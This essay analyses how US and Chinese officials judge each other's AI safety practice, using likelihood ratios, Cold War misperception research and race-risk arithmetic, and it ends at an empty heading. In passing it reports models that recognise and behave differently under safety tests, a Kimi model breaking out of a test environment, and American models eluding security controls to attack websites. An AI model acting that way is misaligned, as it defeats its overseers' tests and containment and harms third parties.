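# Judging a rival's AI safety practice from outside, and the presumption that rivals cut corners

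## What would an outsider have to find out about a rival's AI safety practice?

AI safety practice is the work a developer does to align, test, contain and monitor its AI systems. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. The rest of the work is finding out what harm the system could do and preventing that harm. Most developers of the most capable systems are in the United States and China. Each government has to judge how carefully the other country's developers do this work without being able to inspect their laboratories.

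ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes two opposite claims that people make about China. One is that China cares less about AI risk, because its people are optimistic about technology and the Communist Party regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a scheme to hold China back. The other is that China has recently become serious about the danger, which people repeat whenever Xi Jinping gives a speech on controlling AI or Beijing launches an international initiative.

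There is evidence both that China takes AI safety seriously and that it does not. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slower pace at the frontier, Beijing rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily ran an opinion piece calling his letter a "self-serving bid for profit". In the same weeks, China's minister of state security published an essay on AI risk. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from the advisory firm Trivium China, recounts both the rejection and the essay. Those who think China is serious can also point to its national framework on AI risks, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), drew on influential technical bodies close to the government, leading laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

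Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, thinks that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. That is plausible and would explain how the insult and the essay could appear together. But the speech, the essay and the insult are all statements about policy, and an outsider can't learn from them what an engineer in Hangzhou tested before a release. An official in Beijing could make the same pair of lists about the United States. The Trump administration refused to regulate or to approve any pacing. Yet *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that OpenAI had paused the training of internal models to meet safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed its next big training run from November to January.

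### The parts of safety practice

Alignment training comes after a model has learned from a large amount of text. The developer trains it further on chosen examples and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and keeps to rules. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek says it uses safety data in training and runs red-team tests (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults) throughout development. DeepSeek also publishes an explanation of the basic principles of its training, but a developer that rushed the work would describe those principles in much the same way as one that took its time.

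Outsiders can see only the result of alignment work, which is how the model behaves. Chinese developers' models are often easier to examine than American ones because many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, makes this point in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Although he sells independent assessments and the newspaper is state-owned, the point holds. But even with the weights, outsiders can't see how many weeks the work took, what the developer dropped for lack of time, or whose warning a manager overruled.

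A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape control. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), when DeepSeek tests a candidate for open-weight release, it must turn off the safeguards it runs around its own service, because people who download the model will not have them. An outsider can run similar tests on a released model but cannot see the company's tests on unreleased versions or any results it kept private.

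Outsiders also cannot fully trust their own test results, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found it in several Chinese models. Kimi K2.6, from the developer Moonshot, scored 60% on the laboratory's measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models in general had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

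Containment means keeping a system inside the environment where its developer tests it, for instance on machines with no route to the open internet. Outsiders notice when containment fails badly, because the system turns up on their computers, but they notice nothing when it holds or fails quietly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute. That is evidence about the model and the British environment, but hardly about how well Moonshot contains models in its own test environments. The American incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models eluded security controls and attacked third-party websites, are more direct evidence about the developers' own practice.

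Monitoring means that a developer watches a system while it runs. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, argues that alignment during training is not enough without it, because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can do harm at any step of a task, not only in its final output. A common method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This method can become less effective even if the developer has not been negligent. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Outsiders know about that difficulty because OpenAI chose to disclose it. But they can see one large gap in monitoring for themselves. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot watch what people do with their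 copies. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Then someone has to decide whether to release the model, when, and in what form. These decisions are the most visible part of safety practice, but the reasons for them are among the hardest to find out. In autumn 2026 Alibaba presented the newest version of its flagship, Qwen, without the weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Both companies may have been acting out of care, or out of fear of the law, since China's commerce ministry had just proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Alibaba may also have wanted to sell access to its model instead of giving it away.

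Safety work leaves fewer physical traces than building AI does. A large training cluster needs chips that someone has to make, buy and ship, and a building with cooling and a grid connection. An analyst abroad can estimate the cluster's size from satellite pictures, trade records and power contracts. Safety work uses the same buildings and chips, and much of it consists of people's time and judgement. Two developers could have identical power bills even if only one had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. To an outsider, a skipped month of testing would show up only as an earlier release, if at all, and releases can come early for many other reasons.

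### Disclosure, practice and outcome

People who judge a rival's safety practice often fail to distinguish between what the rival discloses, what it does, and how safe its models are.

Developers disclose their safety practice mainly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card is issued with a particular model and reports its test results and safeguards. DeepSeek's policy showed how loosely such documents follow practice. The company posted it on the evening of 3 December 2026, and on 4 December 观察者网 noticed that it had gone from the website and worked from copies that users had saved. An analyst scoring DeepSeek's disclosure on the 2nd, the 3rd and the 4th would have recorded nothing,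 then a detailed framework, then nothing again, though there is no reason to think that the engineers' work changed twice in those days.

If a company hasn't disclosed its safety practice, an outsider should record it as "Unknown", as the AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* page does under safety policies. American companies also disclose selectively. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests of its models before release. Third parties can disclose results too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a government ministry, invited companies to register models for safety tests in mid-2026 and planned to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because registration was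 voluntary, an outsider could infer little from a company's absence.

Late disclosure is especially easy to misread. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. That September, a paper in *Nature* reported safety findings about it, including the risk of misuse that comes with open release, as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes. The paper proves that DeepSeek had done safety tests by September, but its date doesn't establish whether DeepSeek had done them by January.

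Outsiders can measure the outcome of a rival's safety work themselves. They can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, or agent hijacking, which makes an AI agent follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A centre at NIST, the US government's standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks across a range of fields. NIST reports that the centre found security shortcomings in the DeepSeek models that could put developers and consumers at risk. Those shortcomings matter to users however hard DeepSeek had worked on safety.

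A model's safety is an unreliable guide to its developer's safety practice. A careful developer can end up with an unsafe model because the methods are weak; Li told Ding and Anderson that no existing method can completely eliminate a model's risk. It is also possible to get a fairly safe model with little safety work by borrowing from other developers. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

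### Five explanations for a poor record

Suppose a developer has published few tests and no system card, and its models fail when outsiders test them. At least five explanations could fit this poor record.

A developer may test its models carefully without publishing the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that companies could have tested in private. If a model is at the global frontier in some risk area, DeepSeek's policy allows an open-weights release only when analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, and it calls for an internal record of that margin. A company could follow this rule fully without leaving any evidence that an outsider could find. But while a developer's silence can explain missing documents, it can't explain why a model fails safety tests.

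A rival may be attending to other risks. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes tests that Chinese companies must run and submit to regulators. These take many employee hours, the overwhelming majority of them spent on political and social content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even if that is right, a company drilled in censorship tests is not lazy but is directing its effort elsewhere.

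The developer may lack money or expertise. ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money, more than attitude, is the main constraint on safety work in China, but its argument is about independent organisations and applies only partly to a company like Alibaba.

A rival may not face the danger yet, because its models are weaker. A model that cannot find a flaw in a bank's software needs no elaborate safeguard against doing so, and DeepSeek's policy asks only for routine evaluation of a model that scores below the strongest open-weight model already available. This explanation is becoming less plausible for cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On a harder test of exploiting real vulnerabilities, it trailed only those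 two American models among those Z.ai tested.

Or the developer may be knowingly skipping steps. It understands the measure, has the means to carry it out, and has a model dangerous enough to need it, but omits, weakens or rushes it in order to move faster. Only this last explanation amounts to cutting corners. From here on, "the presumption" means assuming, before examining the evidence, that a rival does this. Chorzempa's fast followers are a borderline case. Relying on another laboratory's alignment methods is sensible if they work on one's own model, but it becomes a shortcut when a developer suspects that they don't and declines to check.

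Distinguishing among the five matters a great deal for predicting how a rival would respond to money, training, a treaty or an example of restraint, but hardly at all for judging whether the rival's model is dangerous.

### The likelihood ratio

Evidence that fits several explanations can still favour one of them, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the rival is careful, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the rival is careless:

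LR = P(evidence | careful) / P(evidence | careless)

The vertical bar means "given that the rival is". A ratio above 1 suggests that the rival is careful, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it is careless. If the ratio is 1, even striking evidence doesn't help tell which it is.

Suppose a diner wonders whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean and sees that the dining room is spotless (all numbers here are invented). If 95 in 100 restaurants with careful kitchens have a spotless dining room, and so do 80 in 100 with careless ones, the ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, and the diner has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the restaurant lets guests walk into the kitchen at any hour, as 30 in 100 careful restaurants and 3 in 100 careless ones do. The ratio is 10. The open kitchen is a costly signal, an act that a careless actor would lose too much by imitating. If the kitchen is closed to guests,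 the ratio is 70/97, or about 0.7. That is only a mild reason for suspicion, because most careful restaurants keep their kitchens closed too.

The same reasoning shows how much a missing test report can prove. Let q be the share of careful developers that don't publish their results, and suppose that careless developers never publish theirs. The probability that a report is missing is then q for a careful developer and 1 for a careless one, so the ratio is q. If half of all careful developers don't publish, the ratio is 0.5. If nine in ten don't, it is 0.9, and a missing report is almost no evidence of carelessness. Anyone who treats silence as damning is assuming that careful developers nearly always publish.

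"Careless" here means knowingly skipping steps, so a developer that is short of money or busy with censorship tests is neither careless nor fully careful. The formula still works in these cases because it can compare any two explanations. With "lacks money" on top and "knowingly skips steps" below, the ratio for a missing report is near 1, because both kinds of developer would probably have nothing to publish.

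Some failings that sound damning are weak evidence that a developer cuts corners, because they are about as common among the better developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight, so its absence at a Chinese company barely distinguishes that company from the best. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, but also that compliance was patchy around the world. The more often careful developers elsewhere fell short of the same commitments, the less the Chinese failure proves.

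## Why do states presume that a rival cuts corners on AI safety?

When evidence is this weak, an outsider's judgment of a rival depends heavily on what the outsider believed beforehand. Political scientists have long studied such beliefs, mainly by looking at the Cold War, when American officials had to guess Soviet intentions from speeches, troop movements and treaty offers.

### The inherent bad faith model

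Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied what John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, said in public about the Soviet Union. Holsti's premise was that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which depends on their wider beliefs about the world. When Dulles thought that Soviet policy had become less hostile, he attributed the change to Soviet weakness, and his general opinion of the country hardly improved.

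Scholars use the term "inherent bad faith model" for the assumption that an opponent is hostile by nature, so any good conduct must come from weakness or trickery. Someone who holds this view would assume that an opponent cutting its army had run out of money or wanted the other side to disarm. An American official who thought about Chinese AI this way would dismiss a new safety framework as propaganda and treat the lack of one as proof of carelessness.

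That official is making a mistake, whatever Chinese developers are really like. Let a be the share of careful developers that publish a framework, and b the share of careless ones that do. The likelihood ratios are then:

LR(framework) = a / b

LR(no framework) = (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Suppose the official thinks that careless developers publish frameworks more often, to hide their carelessness. Say 60 in 100 careless developers publish one, compared with 40 in 100 careful ones (these numbers are also invented). Publishing a framework then has a ratio of 40/60, or about 0.7, which is a mild reason for suspicion. But not publishing one has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, which should reassure the official. If the official instead thinks that frameworks are worthless as evidence, a equals b, and the lack of a framework is worthless as evidence too. No values of a and b make both publishing and not publishing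 count against the rival.

Dulles was one man, and a secretary of state speaks in public partly to keep Congress and allies on his side. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a similar pattern in his statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, on disarmament and on brinkmanship. He tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. This is more evidence about the same speaker, and it doesn't establish what he believed in private. However, Ullrich finds in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only by 1956, three years after Stalin died.

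A state may also sometimes refuse an agreement because it does not want one, even when the refusal looks like misperception. By May 1955 the Americans and Soviets were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, and then the talks failed. Evangelista, a political scientist who used declassified American documents, concludes that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. If he is right, a kinder view of the Soviets would not have produced a treaty. Similarly, a government that already wants to build AI quickly may find it convenient to believe its rival is careless, and proof of the rival's care would not slow it down.

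Yarhi-Milo studied more leaders in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using over 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her cases were how the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration viewed the Soviet Union, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She compared three theories, in which observers judge an adversary's intentions by its costly actions, by its military strength, or by evidence that is vivid and fits their own expectations. The cases best fitted the third theory, selective attention, which predicts that leaders who take office with hawkish views will often discount even costly reassurance as deception or as a product of the adversary's economic or domestic troubles.

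Dulles therefore looks like a strong example of a wider tendency, though three more cases are too few to show how common it is. Yarhi-Milo also left open whether the leaders had judged their adversaries correctly, and British hawks, for example, were right about Hitler.

Her work suggests that AI safety practice will be especially hard to judge calmly. Intelligence agencies prefer to count weapons, but safety practice gives them little to count, which leaves more room for vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China to discuss loss of control over AI. A visitor can learn a lot on such a trip about what Chinese experts think, but may later give more weight to a sincere conversation over dinner than to a dull technical report with more information about what a laboratory did.

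### Character and circumstance

Robert Jervis (1968), another political scientist, argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that such images last because decision-makers fit new information into the images they already have, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He cites an experiment in which people looked at playing cards with the colours reversed, such as black diamonds. They took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

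Jervis also thought that people keep a belief more easily when contrary information arrives bit by bit, because they can dismiss each piece or make a small exception for it. Outsiders usually learn about Chinese safety work this way. They may hear of a speech one month and a research paper the next, and neither seems enough to change anyone's mind.

People also tend to explain a rival's bad conduct by its character and their own by circumstances. According to Jervis, when another state does something unwelcome, officials look for the cause in its motives and seldom ask whether it is reacting to them. They also see the other state as more united than it is, because they don't know its internal quarrels. For example, people in Washington may know that an American company hurried a release because investors were impatient and a manager lost an argument. When a Chinese company does the same,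 they see only the release, so a national habit of cutting corners seems to explain it.

But suspicion is not always a bias. Jervis points out that it is logical to distrust a state's moves if you believe the state is aggressive. Churchill and Chamberlain each fitted ambiguous Nazi actions into his own theory, and Churchill's theory happened to be correct. A government might also act on a suspicion it knows is exaggerated, if trusting a hostile state would do far more harm than a needless arms race. This is a good reason to take precautions, but not to believe that the rival is careless, and it leaves open whether moving faster is a precaution at all.

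Decision-makers most need evidence that fits one theory and not the others. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to break through the blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But the course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well, and Germany invaded. Similarly, an early release of a Chinese model fits the theory that its developer cut corners on safety, but it also fits other theories.

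### China's record of disasters

Some people distrust Chinese AI safety practice for reasons beyond general hostility. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley argue that the Chinese state hides or plays down disasters, so the public cannot demand reform and the government doesn't have to learn from its mistakes. They call this "disaster amnesia". Businesses then take risks because few people hold them to account. The scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and poisoned infant formula in 2008, and the collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011, all led to scapegoating and promises of reform, with limited effects on safety. After the train collision,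 the authorities buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley think this censorship also helps explain Chinese optimism about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

They also argue that officials turn small accidents into large ones by hiding bad news from their superiors. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the early reports for years, and many of them were later promoted. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. It then spent $850 million on preventing another cover-up, but still lost critical weeks at the start of COVID-19.

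Much of this record concerns what officials do after something has gone wrong. It is good evidence that an accident at a Chinese laboratory might stay secret for longer and do more damage, but weaker evidence of whether the laboratory tested its model properly beforehand. The toothpaste and formula scandals are more relevant, because there companies sold dangerous products. But Drexel and Kelley list disasters without giving rates, and a country of China's size will have a long list over several decades. To show that Chinese companies are more careless than American ones, they would need to compare similar industries, and then explain why the comparison should extend to AI laboratories. They give no example of a Chinese developer omitting a safety measure from an AI system.

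The record can still supply a reasonable starting estimate. An outsider can then update it with evidence about AI:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The disaster record might justify a low initial estimate of how likely a Chinese developer is to be careful, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence about a particular developer. Suppose the record persuades an outsider that only one Chinese developer in four is careful, which makes the odds 1 to 3. If a developer then produces evidence that is six times as likely to come from a careful developer as from a careless one, the odds become 6 to 3, and the developer is more likely careful than not. Someone who reasoned as Dulles did would give the evidence no weight and stay at one in four.

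In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), both interviewees were sceptical of the good signs they saw. Kelley said that China's support for international standards raised the question "Is it all for show?", because its conduct at home suggested other priorities. Drexel doubted that the Chinese people who had signed statements on AI risk had much influence. This resembles the bad faith model but isn't quite the same, because verification could have changed Drexel's mind. He said that one shouldn't expect China to follow international norms without solid verification.

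His doubts also date from 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that China's AI community had significantly changed how it viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years. That weakens the claim that few people in China were concerned, though people can discuss a danger without changing how they test for it.

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* makes a more recent version of the argument, using driverless cars as its example. It recalls that provincial governments have often ignored safety and environmental rules to meet Beijing's demands for growth. The State Council now wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years. One bicycle-sharing company had recently moved into driverless cars and planned to have 70,000 of them on the road by 2027. While it was pursuing this plan, one of its test vehicles ran over two pedestrians in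 Hunan. An industry insider doubted that the company could have collected enough road data in six months.

If the insider was right, the company probably took a shortcut. The case is much better evidence about AI than poisoned formula is, but it concerns one newcomer to driverless cars. It is roughly as informative about DeepSeek as an American robotaxi crash would be about Anthropic.

### Limits on criticism

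Kelley told Webster that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection. The authorities harassed and detained doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID-19, and had treated people who warned of SARS and contaminated blood similarly. She thought this probably discouraged others, who could expect severe punishment and little effect from speaking out.

This argument applies to AI laboratories more directly than the list of disasters does. An engineer in Hangzhou who saw a manager drop a test would have few safe places to report it, so the mistake would be less likely to come to light. But it doesn't follow that managers are dropping tests. If engineers would keep quiet whether or not tests were being dropped, the small number of complaints from Chinese engineers is almost no evidence either way.

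### A competitor that is behind

Drexel and Kelley also argue that a challenger usually takes more risks than an established power because it wants to correct an imbalance. They cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, during which a rocket hit a town and killed an unknown number of people. In AI, a developer that is behind has an obvious reason to hurry. If it is also short of chips, every test takes computing time it would like to use for training.

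The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) traces swings in Chinese AI policy to the leadership's view of its technological position and the state of the economy. After DeepSeek's rise, the leaders regained confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. It was the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions, which made policy harder to predict. So even if being behind leads to carelessness, an outsider judging whether China is cutting corners would have to know how far behind its leaders think they are, and whether the economy worries them more.

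A motive to hurry doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a test. The same argument would apply to every American company behind OpenAI or Anthropic, and those two have their own reasons to hurry because they could lose their lead. A follower also has one safety advantage, since it can see what went wrong with the leader's models before building its own. The incentive to hurry is a reason to check trailing developers in both countries more carefully, but hardly to single out China.

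### Different worries

Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, disputed the presumption in *Time* in 2025. He argued that Chinese leaders think AI must be kept under control if it is to advance quickly, and quoted vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who had compared safety to the brakes of a car. This shows that Chinese leaders talk about safety, but it isn't evidence that companies act on it. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites Concordia's own finding that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

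Another reply is that Beijing worries about different risks. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers worry most about political and social harm, including deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan, psychological dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Many American developers expect AI systems to start improving themselves quickly, perhaps beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on self-improvement too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think rapid self-improvement is far off. Jervis noted that it is hard to accept that a rival may have entirely different concerns, especially when one's own seem vital.

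If Chan is right, a Chinese developer that doesn't test for runaway self-improvement may not be cutting corners, because it may not believe that the test matters. This is a strong reply to the accusation of bad faith. It does less to answer the fear of an accident, because the developer still hasn't run the test and may be wrong about how far away the danger is.

Chan relies partly on the fact that Chinese leaders and founders, unlike some American executives, don't warn in public that AI could destroy humanity. But if open criticism is as risky in China as Kelley says, a founder might keep such fears private. Chan's better evidence is that China's rules are mostly about content, labelling and humanlike chatbots. NDTV adds that no Chinese law requires companies to test whether a model could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Companies can still run such tests voluntarily, and DeepSeek's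 risk policy covers both kinds of weapon.

The two countries' worries seem to be converging. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong cyberattack abilities, and Chan reports that the head of China's main security agency later warned of AI-led attacks on critical infrastructure. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, then warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents in which American models had broken out of their test environments. According to NDTV, officials have also drafted a cybercrime law that would make companies monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. These developments show growing concern within the government, but not how much laboratories have changed their testing.

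Kendra Schaefer of Trivium also thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but she doubts that it would be open about an accident. Her episode of the Trivium China Podcast suggests that a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models, but that Beijing, judging by its response to COVID-19, would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

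Chinese writers make many of the same arguments about American companies. Li Zheng (2026), in *携手共防AI“切尔诺贝利时刻”* ("Joining hands to prevent AI's 'Chernobyl moment'"), blames excessive "speed worship" at the frontier of AI. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. He argues that companies need funding, high valuations and market share, so they keep promising stronger models and pay less attention to safety. Drexel and Kelley also begin with Chernobyl, but they draw a lesson about how authoritarian governments handle a crisis, while Li attributes the danger to commercial and national competition.

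Li's argument from incentives has the same weakness as the one about China being behind, because a need for investors doesn't show which tests a company skipped. He also makes the fair criticism that outsiders depend on companies' own disclosures about training data, dangerous capabilities and the adequacy of testing. This applies to Chinese companies too. He proposes third-party evaluations and spot checks by regulators.

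Li also complains that American pre-release testing treats safety as part of preserving the country's technological lead and alliances. That may be true, but a test run for selfish reasons can still find a dangerous capability. Other Chinese critics make the same mistake about motives. NDTV, citing *The New York Times*, says that Chinese media have called American warnings "fear marketing" by companies that want to stay ahead, and China Daily called Anthropic's appeal for a slower pace self-serving. Such warnings could be true even if the companies profit from them.

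Such warnings convince few people in Beijing. Jervis observed that people who don't hide their intentions tend to assume that others see those intentions accurately. American executives who sincerely fear AI may expect their sincerity to be obvious. But to people in Beijing, their companies seem to be asking China to slow down while they are ahead, and the Trump administration has said that America can't slow down because China won't. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, argues that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition. If so, each side will interpret the other's account of the danger as an attempt to gain an advantage.

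The Chinese criticisms, when combined, can become as immune to evidence as Dulles's view of the Soviets. Some writers say that an American company that races ahead worships speed, and others say that one that proposes to slow down is protecting its profits. Each charge could be right about a particular company. But an official in Beijing who accepted both as general rules would not see an American company as careful whether it raced ahead or proposed to slow down.

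Unlike Drexel and Kelley, Chinese critics can point to failures at AI laboratories. Chinese state media widely covered the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese laboratories have had fewer such failures or only disclosed fewer.

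## When does a careless rival justify taking shortcuts oneself?

If officials in Washington and Beijing each suspect the other side of carelessness, they may conclude that they can't afford to be careful themselves. The Trump administration's claim that America can't slow down because China won't is a close relative of this reasoning. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival skips safety work.
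2. The rival's victory would therefore be more dangerous than ours.
3. A shortcut would raise our chance of winning.
4. So a shortcut would lower the total danger.

"Winning" here means being first to build a system powerful enough to settle the competition. The danger is a disaster that would hurt both countries, such as an AI system escaping control.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. The premises compare the rival's victory with a careful victory by the state, but taking a shortcut makes the state's own victory more dangerous too. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the extra chance of winning outweighs the extra danger of winning carelessly, which is the premise that usually fails.

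### How careless the rival has to be

The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the argument. Let w be a state's chance of winning, a the risk that its system causes a disaster if it wins, and r the risk that the rival's system does if the rival wins. Then:

total risk = wa + (1 − w)r

Suppose that a careful state has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster, so the total risk is 0.05 + 0.5r. A shortcut raises its chance of winning to w′ and its own risk to a′. The total risk falls only if

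r > (w′a′ − 0.05) / (w′ − 0.5)

Suppose the state drops its dangerous-capability tests, which raises its chance of winning to 60% and its own risk to 30%. The threshold for the rival's risk is then 0.13/0.10, or 130%. A risk can't exceed 100%, so no belief about the rival could justify dropping the tests. Even if the rival were certain to cause a disaster if it won, dropping them would raise the total risk from 55% to 58%.

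If the state keeps its tests but skips a slow outside review that seldom finds anything, its chance of winning rises to 65%, and its own risk only to 15%. The threshold for the rival's risk is then 0.0475/0.15, or about 32%. Against a rival with a 40% risk of disaster, skipping the review is safer, though it lowers the total risk only from 25% to 23.75%.

Rearranging the condition shows why the bar is so high:

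r > a′ + w(a′ − a) / (w′ − w)

The rival has to be more dangerous than the state will be after taking the shortcut. It has to be more dangerous by some margin, because the state would have won some of the time anyway, and in those cases it now wins with a less safe system. If the rival's risk is 40%, a state that increases its own risk from 10% to 20% has to raise its chance of winning from 50% to more than 75% to reduce the overall risk. Few safety measures are likely to slow the state enough for skipping them to make that much difference.

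The argument is also stronger for a state that is behind than for one that is ahead. Suppose a shortcut adds ten percentage points to a state's chance of winning and raises its own risk from 10% to 15%. If the state starts with an 80% chance of winning, the shortcut lowers the overall risk only if the rival's risk is above 55%. If it starts with a 20% chance, the rival's risk need only be above 25%. An American official who thinks the United States is well ahead should therefore find the argument less persuasive than a Chinese official who thinks China is careful and behind.

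In practice neither official knows r. Suppose that the rival is either careful, with a risk of 10%, or careless, with a risk of 40%. The relevant risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. It passes the 32% threshold only if the state is at least 72% sure that the rival is careless. The outsider who thought that one Chinese developer in four was careful would be 75% sure, which is just enough. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in the rival's favour would remove the justification.

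### Two careful sides

Suppose both states are careful, each with a 10% risk of causing a disaster if it wins, but each believes the other's risk is 40%. Both skip the outside review, and each expects this to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% and make the world slightly safer. But since both have sped up equally, each still has a 50% chance. Whoever wins now has a 15% risk of causing a disaster, so the total risk has risen from 10% to 15%.

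The mistaken belief alone causes much of the harm. If only one of the two states had skipped the review, the total risk would still have risen to 13.25%, because that state would sometimes have won in place of a careful rival.

The argument fails if the rival responds, even when the belief about the rival is correct. Suppose the rival's risk really is 40% and it speeds up enough to make the race even again. Even if it becomes no more dangerous, the total risk is 27.5%, up from 25% at the start. So the third premise holds only while the rival doesn't react. The argument is strongest against a rival so careless that it has no precautions left to skip.

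*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

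Participants chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make them choose it more. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after their preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on it. Participants could also see each other's last move, which rival states mostly can't do.

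### Races without mistaken beliefs

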